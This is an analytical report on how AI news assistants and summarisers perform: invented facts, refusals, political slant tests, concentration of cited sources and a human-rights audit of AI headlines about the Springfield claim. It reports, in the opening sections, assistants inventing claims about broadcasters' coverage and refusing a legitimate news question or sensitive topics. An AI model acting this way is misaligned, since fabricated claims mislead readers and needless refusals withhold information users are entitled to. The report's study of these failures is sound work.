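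Invented facts matter most when people act on them before they can check, as with polling dates, but they also matter when they keep people from consulting other sources. Perplexity told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that RTP had no coverage of a subject on which it had in fact published articles. A reader who believed this would not have looked for them. Perplexity also attributed to GPB the claim that Elon Musk had not given a Nazi salute, because it found no coverage of this on GPB's site.

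AI assistants refused to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the EBU's test. One of these concerned the Frosta case, among the biggest news stories in Norway, in which a doctor was accused of abusing his patients. NRK suspected that the subject of abuse had triggered a safety filter. Such a refusal withholds information the reader asked for, but she at least knows to look elsewhere.

Systematic refusals are much more serious. Lin and Blachez (2026), writing for NewsGuard in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer questions on subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. A government that orders these refusals is restricting the right to receive information and would have to justify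 it, while a company that sets its filter too cautiously would not.

Many of the other faults are minor for readers. ChatGPT called some climate measures "positive", which the Dutch broadcaster NOS considered a value judgment. Perplexity listed nine VRT articles under an answer about the Gulf of Mexico, including one about a 2012 mumps outbreak. Copilot credited ZDF with an analysis by a scientist whom ZDF had reported on. This error matters to ZDF, whose reputation depends on its impartiality, but the reader still received the scientist's view.

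## Tests of political slant and of the range of sources

An AI summary can be accurate in every sentence and still have a political slant, meaning a consistent lean towards one party in its wording, emphasis or choice of sources. Researchers have no perfectly neutral text to compare a summary with, so some compare it with deliberately partisan summaries. Others check whether a model gives equally good answers to mirror-image requests, or ask readers which way a text leans. These methods measure different things, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

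### Default summaries against partisan ones

Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, used Google News to gather 20,344 articles on five issues that divide Americans: abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four language models summarised every article three times, once with no political instruction, once from a pro-Democratic point of view and once from a pro-Republican one.

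The researchers then trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort texts into two groups. For each model and issue, one classifier learned to distinguish the default summaries from the pro-Democratic ones, and another learned to distinguish them from the pro-Republican ones. If the two sets of summaries were indistinguishable, a classifier would be right about half the time. The "polarization index" is the Democratic accuracy minus the Republican accuracy. On average, the classifiers were right roughly 55% of the time against the Democratic versions and 58% against the Republican versions, which gives an index of about −3 points. A negative index means a lean towards the Democrats, because the default summaries were slightly harder to distinguish from the Democratic versions.

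| Polarization index, in points | LLaMA-7B | Mistral-7B | PaLM 2 | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −4.3 | −3.5 | −2.4 | −1.0 |
| Guns | −5.2 | −1.1 | −9.5 | +1.3 |
| Healthcare | −6.1 | −2.8 | −4.1 | +0.8 |
| Immigration | −5.7 | −3.0 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −3.0 | −1.9 | −2.8 | −0.5 |
| Average | −4.9 | −2.5 | −3.9 | 0.0 |

The index is negative in 18 of the 20 combinations, which is hard to attribute to chance, but it is small. A classifier that is right 55% of the time does only slightly better than guessing, so the partisan instruction probably changed the text of many articles very little.

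The index is also limited as a measure of slant, because it shows which partisan version the default summary resembles, and a model wrote both versions. If a model wrote fairly mild Democratic summaries but exaggerated Republican ones, full of fences and border security, a default summary exactly in the middle of American politics would look closer to the Democratic version. The lean could also come from the articles. If the coverage that Google News returned leaned left, a faithful summary would too, and the classifiers never compared a summary with its article. The study therefore gives good evidence that the default summaries leaned, judged by the models' own versions of the two parties, but much weaker evidence that the models introduced the lean.

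No leading assistant today runs on any of the four models. Three were small even in 2024, and the researchers left out GPT-4 because they couldn't afford to generate more than 240,000 summaries with it. The figures therefore don't show how far ChatGPT leans now. The method is still useful, since it works on any model, and so is one comparison in the table. Vicuna is a LLaMA model that its developers trained further, yet LLaMA had the strongest lean of the four and Vicuna had none on average. Further training can probably change a model's political lean a good deal, in either direction.

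### What the companies measured

OpenAI and Anthropic test something else, namely whether a model treats people of different politics alike.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The immigration questions range from one that condemns racism at the border, through a neutral one about the border's role in security and the economy, to one that calls the situation an invasion and asks for the military. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing to answer without good reason.

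The models showed little bias when answering neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate bias when answering emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal questions led to more bias than charged conservative ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, the worst of the older models scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers OpenAI prepared to illustrate objectivity scored above 0, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

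OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The rate among political responses would be higher, because the total includes responses such as recipes and computer code. If one response in 200 touched on politics, 0.01% of all responses would equal 2% of the political ones. OpenAI says the rarity of politically slanted questions helps explain the low figure.

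Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request in a pair might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of a Democratic health policy, and the other for one in favour of the Republican alternative. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges whether the two responses are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. If a model writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, it gets a low score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

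The differences among the top four are too small to matter. The gap below them is harder to interpret because the models ran under different conditions. Claude had its usual standing instructions on neutrality, which Anthropic found can make a substantial difference. GPT-5 and Gemini had none, though Gemini still came first. The test therefore compared Claude as it runs in the app with a version of GPT-5 that differs somewhat from the one in ChatGPT.

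Claude was grading its own work, so Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample as a check. The two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. This rules out crude favouritism but not a lean that both graders share, since two graders who both take a liberal phrase for the neutral one will agree about it. The graders also disagreed over what counts as help. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked. This affected Llama 4's score most.

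Neither company's test would detect the slant that Vijay and colleagues looked for. A model that writes equally good essays for each side would get full marks on Anthropic's test, even if it began every ordinary summary of the pension debate with the government's case. Anthropic also tested only single exchanges, mostly about American politics, whereas Adam Johnson's conversation about his ballot lasted hours. Both companies train their models towards the qualities they then measure, so a high score partly shows that the training worked.

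Fewer tests cover newer models, though Anthropic ran an even-handedness evaluation on a model from June 2026. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) describes a Washington Post test that put controversial political questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other chatbots. ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments, while Gemini gave arguments from both sides. Anthropic's test had also rated Gemini more even-handed than GPT-5. The two tests were very different and covered models from different years, so their agreement on the order is mild evidence that the difference between the companies is real. Forum AI's experts also judged partisan lean, but their 90% failure rate combines it with factual errors.

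### What readers see, and what a left-right scale misses

Researchers can ask readers to judge slant instead of defining it themselves. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors had people rate how models discussed contentious topics. Harrison (2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias. The Democrats' ratings are stronger evidence of slant, because Republicans might see bias in any text that doesn't take their side, while Democrats had no such reason to complain about answers that leaned their way. The researchers could also prompt many of the models to take a more neutral stance, and more users trusted the result.

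Readers can only rate the text they see, though. Someone who read ChatGPT's account of the West Virginia Senate race might find its tone fair without noticing what it left out. A reader may also mistake an accurate but unwelcome statement for slant. These ratings measure whether an answer seems fair, which matters for trust but is only part of what a voter needs.

American tests also miss political slant that doesn't fall between Democrats and Republicans. Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, asked six models to assess press freedom in 180 countries and compared the answers with the expert-based World Press Freedom Index. All six models generally rated press freedom lower than the experts did. Even DeepSeek, whose ratings were closest to the experts', rated 71% of countries as less free than the experts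 did. The models underestimated press freedom most in the countries where the experts rated it highest.

Loaiza and colleagues suggest that models learn from the large amount of criticism that journalists in free countries publish about their own governments and media, while censors elsewhere keep such criticism out of the training text. This hypothesis would explain the pattern well, and it would mean that a model can pick up a bias from honest reporting.

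Five of the six models also rated their home country more favourably than their treatment of other countries would predict. DeepSeek put China nearly 20 points above the experts' score on a 100-point scale. Gemini and ChatGPT favoured the United States relative to other countries. The comparison depends on a single index, and the researchers did not vary their prompts systematically. Still, a model's bias towards its home country probably poses a greater risk to a reader in Nairobi or Jakarta than its slant on American healthcare does, and the companies' tests barely cover that bias.

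### Can an answer be neutral?

All these methods treat slant as a departure from a neutral point, and some scholars doubt that such a point exists. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, point out that the middle of the political spectrum is itself a position, which moderates hold and others reject. Silence isn't neutral either, because it tends to favour whoever is already stronger. Nor could anyone confirm that an answer was neutral, because they would have to predict its consequences or know what its makers intended.

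They add two technical reasons. People with opinions wrote the training text and rated the answers. Each response also depends partly on chance, so a model that was neutral on average would still sometimes give slanted answers.

It does not follow that all answers are equally slanted. Fisher and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to get closer to it. Applied to a voter's question about whether the pension age should rise to 67, they would look something like this:

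| Approximation | What the voter would get | A cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | no answer | she learns nothing |
| Avoidance | the current pension age and how pensions work | the fact chosen may look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | the main arguments for and against | long answers, and weak arguments beside strong ones |
| Output transparency | an answer with a label saying which way it leans | the lean is still there |
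| Uniform neutrality | the same answer as every other user | less control over what she sees |
| Reflective neutrality | an answer from a model that shares her politics | little exposure to the other side |
| System transparency | a general notice about the assistant's lean | she has to allow for it herself |
| Neutrality through diversity | a choice of assistants with different leans | she has to know that they differ |

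The choice among these affects the rights in the Covenant. Refusal is the easiest to carry out, and a company nervous about elections will be tempted to choose it. But Article 19(2) protects ideas of all kinds, and a voter who asks for the arguments and gets none is worse off than one who gets an imperfect selection. Refusal can also create a slant if a model declines requests from one side more often than from the other.

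Uniform and reflective neutrality conflict. An assistant that remembers a user's party and adapts to it would satisfy the reflective version. This is close to what worried Rafael Batista, but people may well want it, since they tend to prefer models that reinforce their views. States United tested whether browsing history made a difference by asking Google election questions both anonymously and through an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing. It found that Google was inconsistent in directing voters to authoritative election sources in both cases.

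Reasonable pluralism is the closest of the eight to what most people mean by a fair answer, and the most open to the objection that balance can misstate facts. An assistant that gave equal room to the false story blaming Ukraine for the shelling of the Kyiv monastery would leave its reader wrongly unsure about who was responsible. Fisher and colleagues call this "both-sidesism". They also note that the quality of information may differ between political camps, in which case a model could become more balanced only by using worse sources.

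The objection also applies to the paired tests. Anthropic's grader checks whether the evidence on both sides is similarly strong. When a user asks for the research behind two opposing claims and only one has much research, an honest model gives stronger evidence in one answer than in the other and may lose points for it.

Supporters of balance can reply that most political questions are not like the monastery. Whether 67 is too old to lay bricks for a living, and whether young workers should pay for earlier retirement, are matters of judgment on which a summary ought to give several views. How much the reform would save is a matter for evidence. A good answer would treat these two kinds of question differently, which is usually possible. Deciding which true facts to put first is harder, because evidence cannot settle the order. Newspapers have always shown their slant in this choice, including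 in their headlines.

### Which outlets AI search cites

OpenAI left web search out of its test because separate systems find and select the sources. This is a big omission for political news, since even an even-handed model will write a one-sided answer if its sources are one-sided.

Evertune, a company that sells data on AI answers, reports in *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* that news outlets and similar independent sites made up about 86% of ChatGPT's sources on midterm questions, compared with 41% for all the prompts it ran in July. This is reassuring about the type of source, but the 86% could still come from very few outlets, or from unsuitable ones.

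The Washington Post reviewed thousands of AI responses to questions about voting and found that chatbots repeatedly cited three small, new websites. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) reported that ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. Ben Torres Ezrick, a technology executive, built the site to make information easier for voters to find, and hoped that chatbots would use it too. Teams of AI agents collected the material on thousands of candidates.

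A Chinese account of the same investigation, 凤凰网's *一个几乎没人访问的网站，如何成为AI的信息来源？* (2026), describes some of the errors. The site credited the Ohio senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the mistake to the Post's reporters. The site also merged two Californian candidates, both named Robert Garcia, into one profile. Of all the sources the chatbots cited, 16% were AI-generated.

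Concentration can also build up quickly. In the Post's first round of tests, Claude relied on established voter guides from nonprofits. By the second round, it was frequently linking to the Ballot Brief, according to a passage quoted in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026).

Sites with an open or concealed partisan purpose enter chatbot answers in the same way. When NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive House races, 19 responses, about half the total, cited at least one article from a network of sites that look like local newspapers and promote Democrats. One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the candidate Sean McCann. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) recounts that when NPR asked which candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed McCann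 first and linked to the Beacon. Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so searching the web does not inevitably produce this result. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, could not establish who was behind the sites.

Right-leaning outlets gain from the same openness. Gehrke, in *What Happened When Voters Used AI Search in the Texas Senate Primaries*, found that Fox News and the Free Beacon appeared regularly in AI summaries about the Democrat Jasmine Crockett, and that right-leaning sources appeared about a third as often in summaries about her rival James Talarico. He doubts that Talarico had attracted much less criticism, and attributes the difference to right-wing sites having worked less hard, or with less success, to get that criticism into AI search.

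Publishers' decisions contribute to this. Miyazaki and Hall found that five AI models from three companies all recommended Japan's Communist Party to left-leaning voters, even though there were other left-leaning parties. They attribute this to the party's unusually open website and to major Japanese news outlets blocking AI systems. Publishers are within their rights to block crawlers to protect their income, but doing so may leave AI users relying on party material instead of journalism.

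### Counting effective sources

Percentages like these are hard to compare. Copilot cited the Ballot Brief in 75% of its answers, but if a typical answer had five citations and no more than one was to the Ballot Brief, the site would account for 15% of all citations.

Once the shares are known, a formula from information theory, entropy, turns them into a single number. With p standing for each outlet's share of the citations,

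H = −Σ p log₂ p

The result, H, is in bits. Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equally used sources that would have the same spread.

If an assistant cites five outlets equally, each has a share of 0.2. Since log₂ 0.2 is about −2.32, each outlet contributes 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.464 bits. The total is 2.32 bits, and 2 to the power 2.32 is about 5, so the outlets count as five effective sources, as they should.

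Now suppose the assistant still cites five outlets, but one has 80% of the citations and the others 5% each. The large outlet contributes 0.8 × 0.322 = 0.258 bits. Each small one contributes 0.05 × 4.322 = 0.216 bits, or 0.864 together. The total is about 1.12 bits, and 2 to the power 1.12 is about 2.2. The answers would still link to five outlets, but the reader's sources would be about as varied as if she had used two outlets and occasionally a third.

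The formula's result depends on how an outlet is defined. VisionHeight, a digital security firm, linked the ten sites in NPR's test to a larger group of 37, and each of the ten candidates also had a second site that published only opinion articles in their favour. If an answer cited five sites equally and two of them belonged to one candidate's pair, counting websites would give five effective sources. Counting the pair as one outlet gives shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, an entropy of 1.92 bits and 3.8 effective sources. The Next Web describes a more innocent version of the problem, in which chatbots cite syndicated or AI-summarised copies of an article instead of the original. An answer that linked to five copies of one Reuters report would also count as having five effective sources.

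Entropy measures how concentrated the sources are, but it doesn't measure their viewpoints. Five socialist magazines can score the same as five papers from across the political spectrum, so assessing slant also requires the other tests.

### Why information could become more uniform

A single disease can destroy a monoculture, a field with only one kind of plant. Vijay and colleagues apply the idea to AI, suggesting that if companies train similar models on similar data, the models' output may converge, and many people will get the same narrow account of the news.

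A narrower range of sources can matter even if AI is no worse than newspapers. Suppose five newspapers each get a certain kind of fact wrong one time in ten, independently. All five will be wrong together only once in 100,000 times. If their readers all move to one assistant that is also wrong one time in ten, the average reader is misinformed exactly as often as before, but one time in ten everybody is wrong together, and nobody has a colleague who read a better account. The same applies to which stories get attention. People who read different papers will hear from each other about stories their own paper left out.

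AI could also narrow the range of material it draws on. Suppose 70% of published articles on an issue give one reading of events and 30% give another. Language models tend to produce what is likely, so assume that a model exaggerates the majority, in a way that can be represented by squaring each share and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. The minority reading then falls from 30% of the articles to about 16% of the AI's output. If that output were the next system's only source material, the minority share would fall to about 3%, and after one more round to about 0.1%.

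If instead half of the new articles in each round still came from reporters, whose work kept the original 70–30 split, the minority reading would decline more gently and settle at about 17%. The squaring and the half are both assumptions, but the simulation shows that the outcome depends on how much new reporting keeps coming in. If publishers are right that AI summaries are cutting the money for reporting, the loss of reporters would make the news even more uniform. The 16% of chatbot sources that were AI-generated suggests that the loop has begun to form, at least for election guides, though that share is far below the half in the example.

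The similarity between the models is less clear than some summaries of the research suggest. Vijay and colleagues report that the models shared, on average, 55% of their most distinctive Democratic vocabulary and 52% of their Republican vocabulary. These averages include each model's 100% overlap with itself, and without those self-comparisons they fall to about 41% and 37%. The words also come from the deliberately partisan summaries, so the overlap shows, unsurprisingly, that the models have similar ideas of how Democrats and Republicans talk. The highest overlap, 62%, was between LLaMA and Vicuna, a model derived from it.

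The Japanese case is better evidence of convergence, because five models gave the same practical advice for a reason external to all of them. But ChatGPT and Gemini differed in the Post's test, and ChatGPT cited the sites posing as local news while Google's products did not. A single system also provides some variety, though by accident, because its output changes from one run to the next, as Google's did when Grossman and colleagues repeated identical searches.

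### The case that AI widens the view

Many people never read five newspapers. Someone who has read only the same conservative daily for thirty years has one effective source, and an AI Overview that draws on about nine pages could easily give her more. Assistants also sometimes mention opposing views without being asked. In Anthropic's test, which included many requests for one-sided work such as persuasive essays, Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its responses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%.

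The optimists mostly count the sources each reader has, while the pessimists mostly count the sources the public has as a whole. In a country with twenty equally popular newspapers, where everyone reads exactly one, each reader has one effective source and the public has twenty. If everyone switches to an assistant that draws equally on the same nine papers for every question, each reader has nine effective sources, but so does the public. The individual's right to receive information is better served, but the pluralism that the state is supposed to guarantee has shrunk, and the eleven papers that the assistant ignores may not survive.

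An individual reader also gains less from an AI summary of nine sources than from reading nine newspapers, because the summary merges their accounts into one. To read the separate accounts she would have to open the links, and Pew found that people hardly ever do. Asking for more is easier in a conversation, where she can tell Claude to put the unions' case against the pension reform as strongly as the unions would, but this helps her only if she thinks to ask.

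## A human rights audit of AI-written headlines

Researchers who count AI errors or measure slant rarely say which human rights these problems affect. Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025) tried to make that connection in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*. They had five models write headlines for news stories about a false claim, then scored the headlines for risks to access to information and freedom of thought.

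### From principles to measurements

The framework adapts the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which expect companies to look for the harm their business may do to people. An evaluator first chooses a task by taking a real use of the model and working out whose rights it could affect, giving priority to tasks that many people or vulnerable people depend on. She then designs metrics by defining harmful outputs and deciding how to count them. Finally, she judges what the counts mean for each right.

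The analysis considers a harm's scale (how serious it would be), scope (how many people it would reach), remediability (whether anyone could put it right afterwards) and likelihood. The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a guide to the Principles, defines the severity of an impact by the first three. Raman and colleagues add likelihood, following the consultancy BSR. The UN guide gives severity more weight, and likelihood mainly helps a company decide what to tackle first. A rare headline that turns readers against a minority could therefore matter more than a clumsy one that appears every day.

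An evaluator can estimate three of the four dimensions from a model's output. The share of bad outputs is a proxy for likelihood, a severity score for scale, and differences between social groups for scope. The fourth, remediability, depends on what happens to the output afterward, since a newspaper editor may catch a bad headline that an automatic news feed would publish.

### Fourteen stories about one false claim

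In the US presidential debate of 10 September 2024, Donald Trump claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating residents' pets. The moderators corrected him on air, but the claim spread quickly. Raman and colleagues chose this episode because it shows how a model handles a well-known falsehood, and because the falsehood was about an ethnic minority. They chose headlines because newsrooms already use AI to write them and many people read only the headline.

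Raman and colleagues took one article from each of 14 outlets, all from 10 to 12 September. They class six of the outlets as national, four as international and three as local to Ohio. The other, the Haitian Times, serves the Haitian diaspora. Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick each wrote headlines for every article. The researchers also tried Grok, but its output was rarely coherent.

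Journalists word their requests differently, so the audit used 12 versions of the instruction, covering every combination of three choices. The instruction asked for a "clear, unbiased" headline, a "factual, informative" one or simply a headline. It did or did not specify Associated Press (AP) style. It asked for a headline that summarised the article or just for one to go with it.

Raman and colleagues do not state how many headlines each model wrote for each of the 168 combinations of 14 articles and 12 wordings. It was very probably 100, which makes 16,800 headlines per model and 84,000 in total. The models' rates in the appendix all work out to whole numbers out of 16,800, and no smaller multiple of 168 fits them all. Gemini, for example, made 5.756% of headlines more partisan and reversed the lean of 0.149%, which are 967 and 25 out of 16,800.

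The 84,000 headlines are a large sample of how these models handle these articles but a very small sample of news, since they all come from 14 stories about one event.

### Scoring a headline

For access to information, by which they mean the wider right to receive it, Raman and colleagues sorted the headlines into three types:

- An explicit correction states that the claim is false, as in "Trump falsely claims immigrants are eating pets in US".
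- An implicit correction discredits the claim less directly, as in "Ohio Leaders Deny Claims of Haitian Migrants Eating Pets".
- A headline with no correction mentions or implies the claim and leaves it standing, as in "Trump Renews Claim Haitian Migrants in Ohio Are Eating Pets".

Raman and Chabot labelled 120 AI headlines and the 14 original ones by hand. Their labels agreed well, with a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A program then labelled the full set by searching for keywords. Its labels matched the human ones about 79% of the time, so gaps of a point or two between models mean very little.

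Whether a headline counts as an explicit or an implicit correction can depend on one word. "Trump Repeats Debunked Claims About Haitian Immigrants During Debate" counts as implicit, though few readers would find "debunked" less clear than "false".

For freedom of thought, Raman and colleagues did not assume that any headline was neutral. They asked whether the AI headline leaned further left or right than the journalist's headline on the same article, and built a left-right scale to measure this:

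1. They described headlines with a set of labels, such as whether a headline called Trump's statement false or racist, and found the combination that went most strongly with left-leaning coverage. This became the left pole.
2. For the right pole, they took the combination that differed most from the left one. They measured the difference by Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps label by label. The combinations (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), for instance, are 3 apart.
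3. A language model converted each headline into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers in which texts of similar meaning get similar numbers. A small neural network learned to predict these numbers from the labels, which let the researchers place both poles among the headlines.
4. A headline's score is its position along the line from the left pole to the right one.

If l and r are the poles and e is the headline, the score is

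s = e · (r − l) / |r − l|

Suppose each headline is represented by two numbers instead of 768, with the left pole at (0, 0) and the right pole at (4, 3), a distance of 5 apart. A journalist's headline at (2, 1) scores (2 × 4 + 1 × 3) / 5 = 2.2, just left of the middle. An AI headline at (1, 1) scores 1.4, which is further left. If that change is statistically significant, the AI has amplified the original's lean. If the AI headline is instead significantly right of the middle, the AI has reversed the lean.

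To check the scale, Raman and colleagues compared the scores with the annotators' own left-right ratings. The correlation was 0.759, where 1 would mean both put the headlines in the same order. They also report 0.759 for agreement between the two annotators, which may be a coincidence or a misprint. It is more worrying that the wording labels tracked the annotators' ratings closely for journalists' headlines (0.853) but much less closely for AI headlines (0.444), which are the ones that matter here. The right end of the scale is also doubtful, because it represents the opposite of left-leaning coverage rather than real right-leaning headlines.

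### What the models wrote

| Model | Explicit correction | Implicit correction | No correction | Lean amplified | Lean reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65.8% | 20.4% | 13.8% | 0.48% | 0.83% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.0% | 32.4% | 17.7% | 2.02% | 0.00% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 30.8% | 12.8% | 3.00% | 0.08% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.3% | 30.5% | 23.3% | 5.76% | 0.15% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.2% | 27.0% | 24.8% | 3.54% | 0.11% |
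| All five | 53.3% | 28.2% | 18.5% | 3.0% | 0.2% |

More than four in five headlines corrected the claim in some way. Raman and colleagues rank Claude best and Llama worst. Claude wrote the most explicit corrections and Llama most often left the claim uncorrected, but GPT-4o failed to correct it slightly less often than Claude (12.8% against 13.8%). The keyword program is too rough to separate GPT-4o from Claude, but Llama probably did perform worse than both.

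Large shifts in political lean were rare. Gemini amplified the journalist's lean most often, and Claude least often. Claude reversed the lean most often, but in fewer than one headline in a hundred.

Raman and colleagues also measured how close each headline was to its article and how much each model's headlines varied. GPT-4o's headlines varied about three times as much as DeepSeek's. The researchers suggest that low variety may indicate ideological uniformity and high variety may indicate instability, so it is unclear which model did better.

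### Headlines that name the group

Raman and colleagues checked how many of the headlines without a correction mentioned Haitians, because an uncorrected claim can do more harm if the headline names the people it is about. Claude had the highest share, 72.8%. They conclude that Claude's failures tend to emphasise ethnicity and so widen the scope of the risk.

But Claude's 72.8% and Llama's 69.1% are shares of the headlines that left the claim uncorrected, and Claude had fewer of those. Out of 1,000 headlines, Claude left the claim uncorrected in about 138, and 72.8% of 138 is about 100. For Llama, the figures are about 248 and 171.

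| Out of 1,000 headlines | No correction | Share of these naming Haitians | Uncorrected and naming Haitians |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128 | 51.9% | 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 138 | 72.8% | 100 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 177 | 71.8% | 127 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 233 | 62.9% | 147 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 248 | 69.1% | 171 |

Claude goes from worst to second best. The share can mislead badly when failures are rare. A model that failed ten times in 1,000 and named the group in eight of those headlines would have a share of 80%. One that failed 500 times and named the group in 250 would have a share of 50% but produce 31 times as many harmful headlines. For Haitians in Springfield, the number of these headlines matters more than the share.

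The models mentioned Haitians far more often than journalists did, by 58 to 69 percentage points. Only two of the 14 original headlines named them, in the Columbus Dispatch and the Haitian Times, so the AI headlines overall must have named them about 73% to 83% of the time. If so, all five models named Haitians less often when they failed to correct the claim than they did overall. Claude named them in about 73% of its failures and about 83% of its headlines overall, which contradicts the idea that its failures put special emphasis on ethnicity.

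It is also unclear whether naming Haitians harms them. If a headline reports that Trump made a false claim about Haitians, readers learn whom he wronged. Writing "immigrants" instead spreads the suspicion to many more people. Raman and colleagues accept that omitting the group can also do harm by hiding the racial target of the claim.

### The journalists' own headlines

Raman and colleagues publish the 14 original headlines but give correction rates only for the models. Readers can use their definitions to score the journalists' headlines too.

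Six of the originals, those in the Wall Street Journal, Reuters, AP, USA Today, the New York Times and the Guardian, call the claim false. Four discredit it less directly. The BBC, Sky News and the Cincinnati Enquirer report that Ohio officials rejected it, and the Haitian Times calls Trump's claims racist. The remaining four, in Fox, the Columbus Dispatch, the Toledo Blade and Russia Today, contain no correction.

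The journalists corrected the claim explicitly in 43% of their headlines, implicitly in 29% and not at all in 29%. All five models left it uncorrected less often than the journalists did. Each of the journalists' headlines accounts for seven percentage points, and someone else might classify the Haitian Times headline differently, so these results are far from proof that AI writes better headlines. But the comparison a newsroom would need, between the models and the journalists, does not support the idea that using AI made this coverage less accurate.

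Some of the failures are hard to blame on anyone. The Toledo Blade's article was about Findlay, another Ohio town, and its efforts to welcome immigrants. An AI headline about Findlay's mayor and the town's growing Haitian population counts as a failure because it mentions the "Springfield Controversy" without saying that the rumour was false, but that correction would be out of place in a headline about Findlay. None of the journalists' headlines on the Blade, Dispatch and Fox articles are about whether the claim was true. Those three articles were the source of 21% of the AI headlines and may account for many of the failures.

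### Corrections that count as bias

The two sets of scores can also conflict. Reuters wrote "At debate, Trump shares falsehoods about pet-eating, infanticide". One of the models wrote "Trump Makes False Claims, Spreads Viral Misinformation During Debate With Harris" and added that the moderators had checked his statements. The model's headline does as well as possible on the information measure, but Raman and colleagues give it as their example of partisan amplification, which they treat as a risk to freedom of thought.

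The paper's example of a reversal has the same problem. The Columbus Dispatch's headline was about how Haitians and other residents of Springfield felt about being at the centre of the debate. A model wrote instead that Trump's "unsubstantiated claims" had caused controversy in the town. The complaint that the new headline changes the subject is fair, but the headline also adds a correction that the original did not have.

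The cause is probably the choice of story. The false claim came from a Republican candidate, so every correction counted against one side. Of the six original headlines that call the claim false, four came from outlets that the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check places left of centre and only one from an outlet to the right. A scale built from this coverage will partly measure how strongly a headline calls the claim false. That makes the 3.0% hard to read as a rate of bias, though it doesn't explain the ranking of the models, since Claude wrote the most explicit corrections and amplified least.

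The scale can also miss a risk. If a model had copied Russia Today's headline, "Trump's running mate claims immigrants eat cats", the scale would have recorded no risk to freedom of thought because the copy preserved the original's lean. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that journalists' headlines have their own biases, and that matching them does not always protect readers.

### From scores to ratings

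For access to information, Raman and colleagues rate scale as medium, scope as high and likelihood as medium. For freedom of thought, they rate scale as high, scope as medium and likelihood as high. They consider remediability limited for both rights. People often see headlines on social media and may never see a correction, and a first impression from a headline is hard to change.

The likelihood ratings are hard to reconcile with the results. Headlines left the claim uncorrected 18.5% of the time, which was rated "medium", while amplification and reversal together occurred about 3.2% of the time and were rated "high". The frequent references to Haitians may explain the higher rating, but Raman and colleagues do not say how much weight they gave those references.

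The audit departs from the usual meaning of scope, which the UN guide defines as the number of people affected. Betsy Popken gave the same definition at a symposium described in the National Academies' *Issues at the Intersection of Engineering and Human Rights* (2025). The audit instead measures scope by whether a headline names the group, so a headline that ten people read would get the same score as one that reached ten million.

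The legal basis for the freedom of thought rating is also loose. Raman and colleagues define the right as holding opinions without interference and cite Article 18, although those words come from Article 19(1). More importantly, they did not measure consent, concealment or Shaheed's other factors for manipulation. Most of those factors weigh against calling a headline manipulative if a newspaper editor has approved it. Small changes in wording are weak evidence of a "high" risk to an absolute right.

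The audit did not involve readers, so it cannot show that a shift on the scale changes what anyone thinks. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) did test readers, who judged headlines that AI had "debiased" to be less biased than the originals. However, the effects on perceived bias and on trust differed between political groups, and a score computed from the words alone cannot capture those differences.

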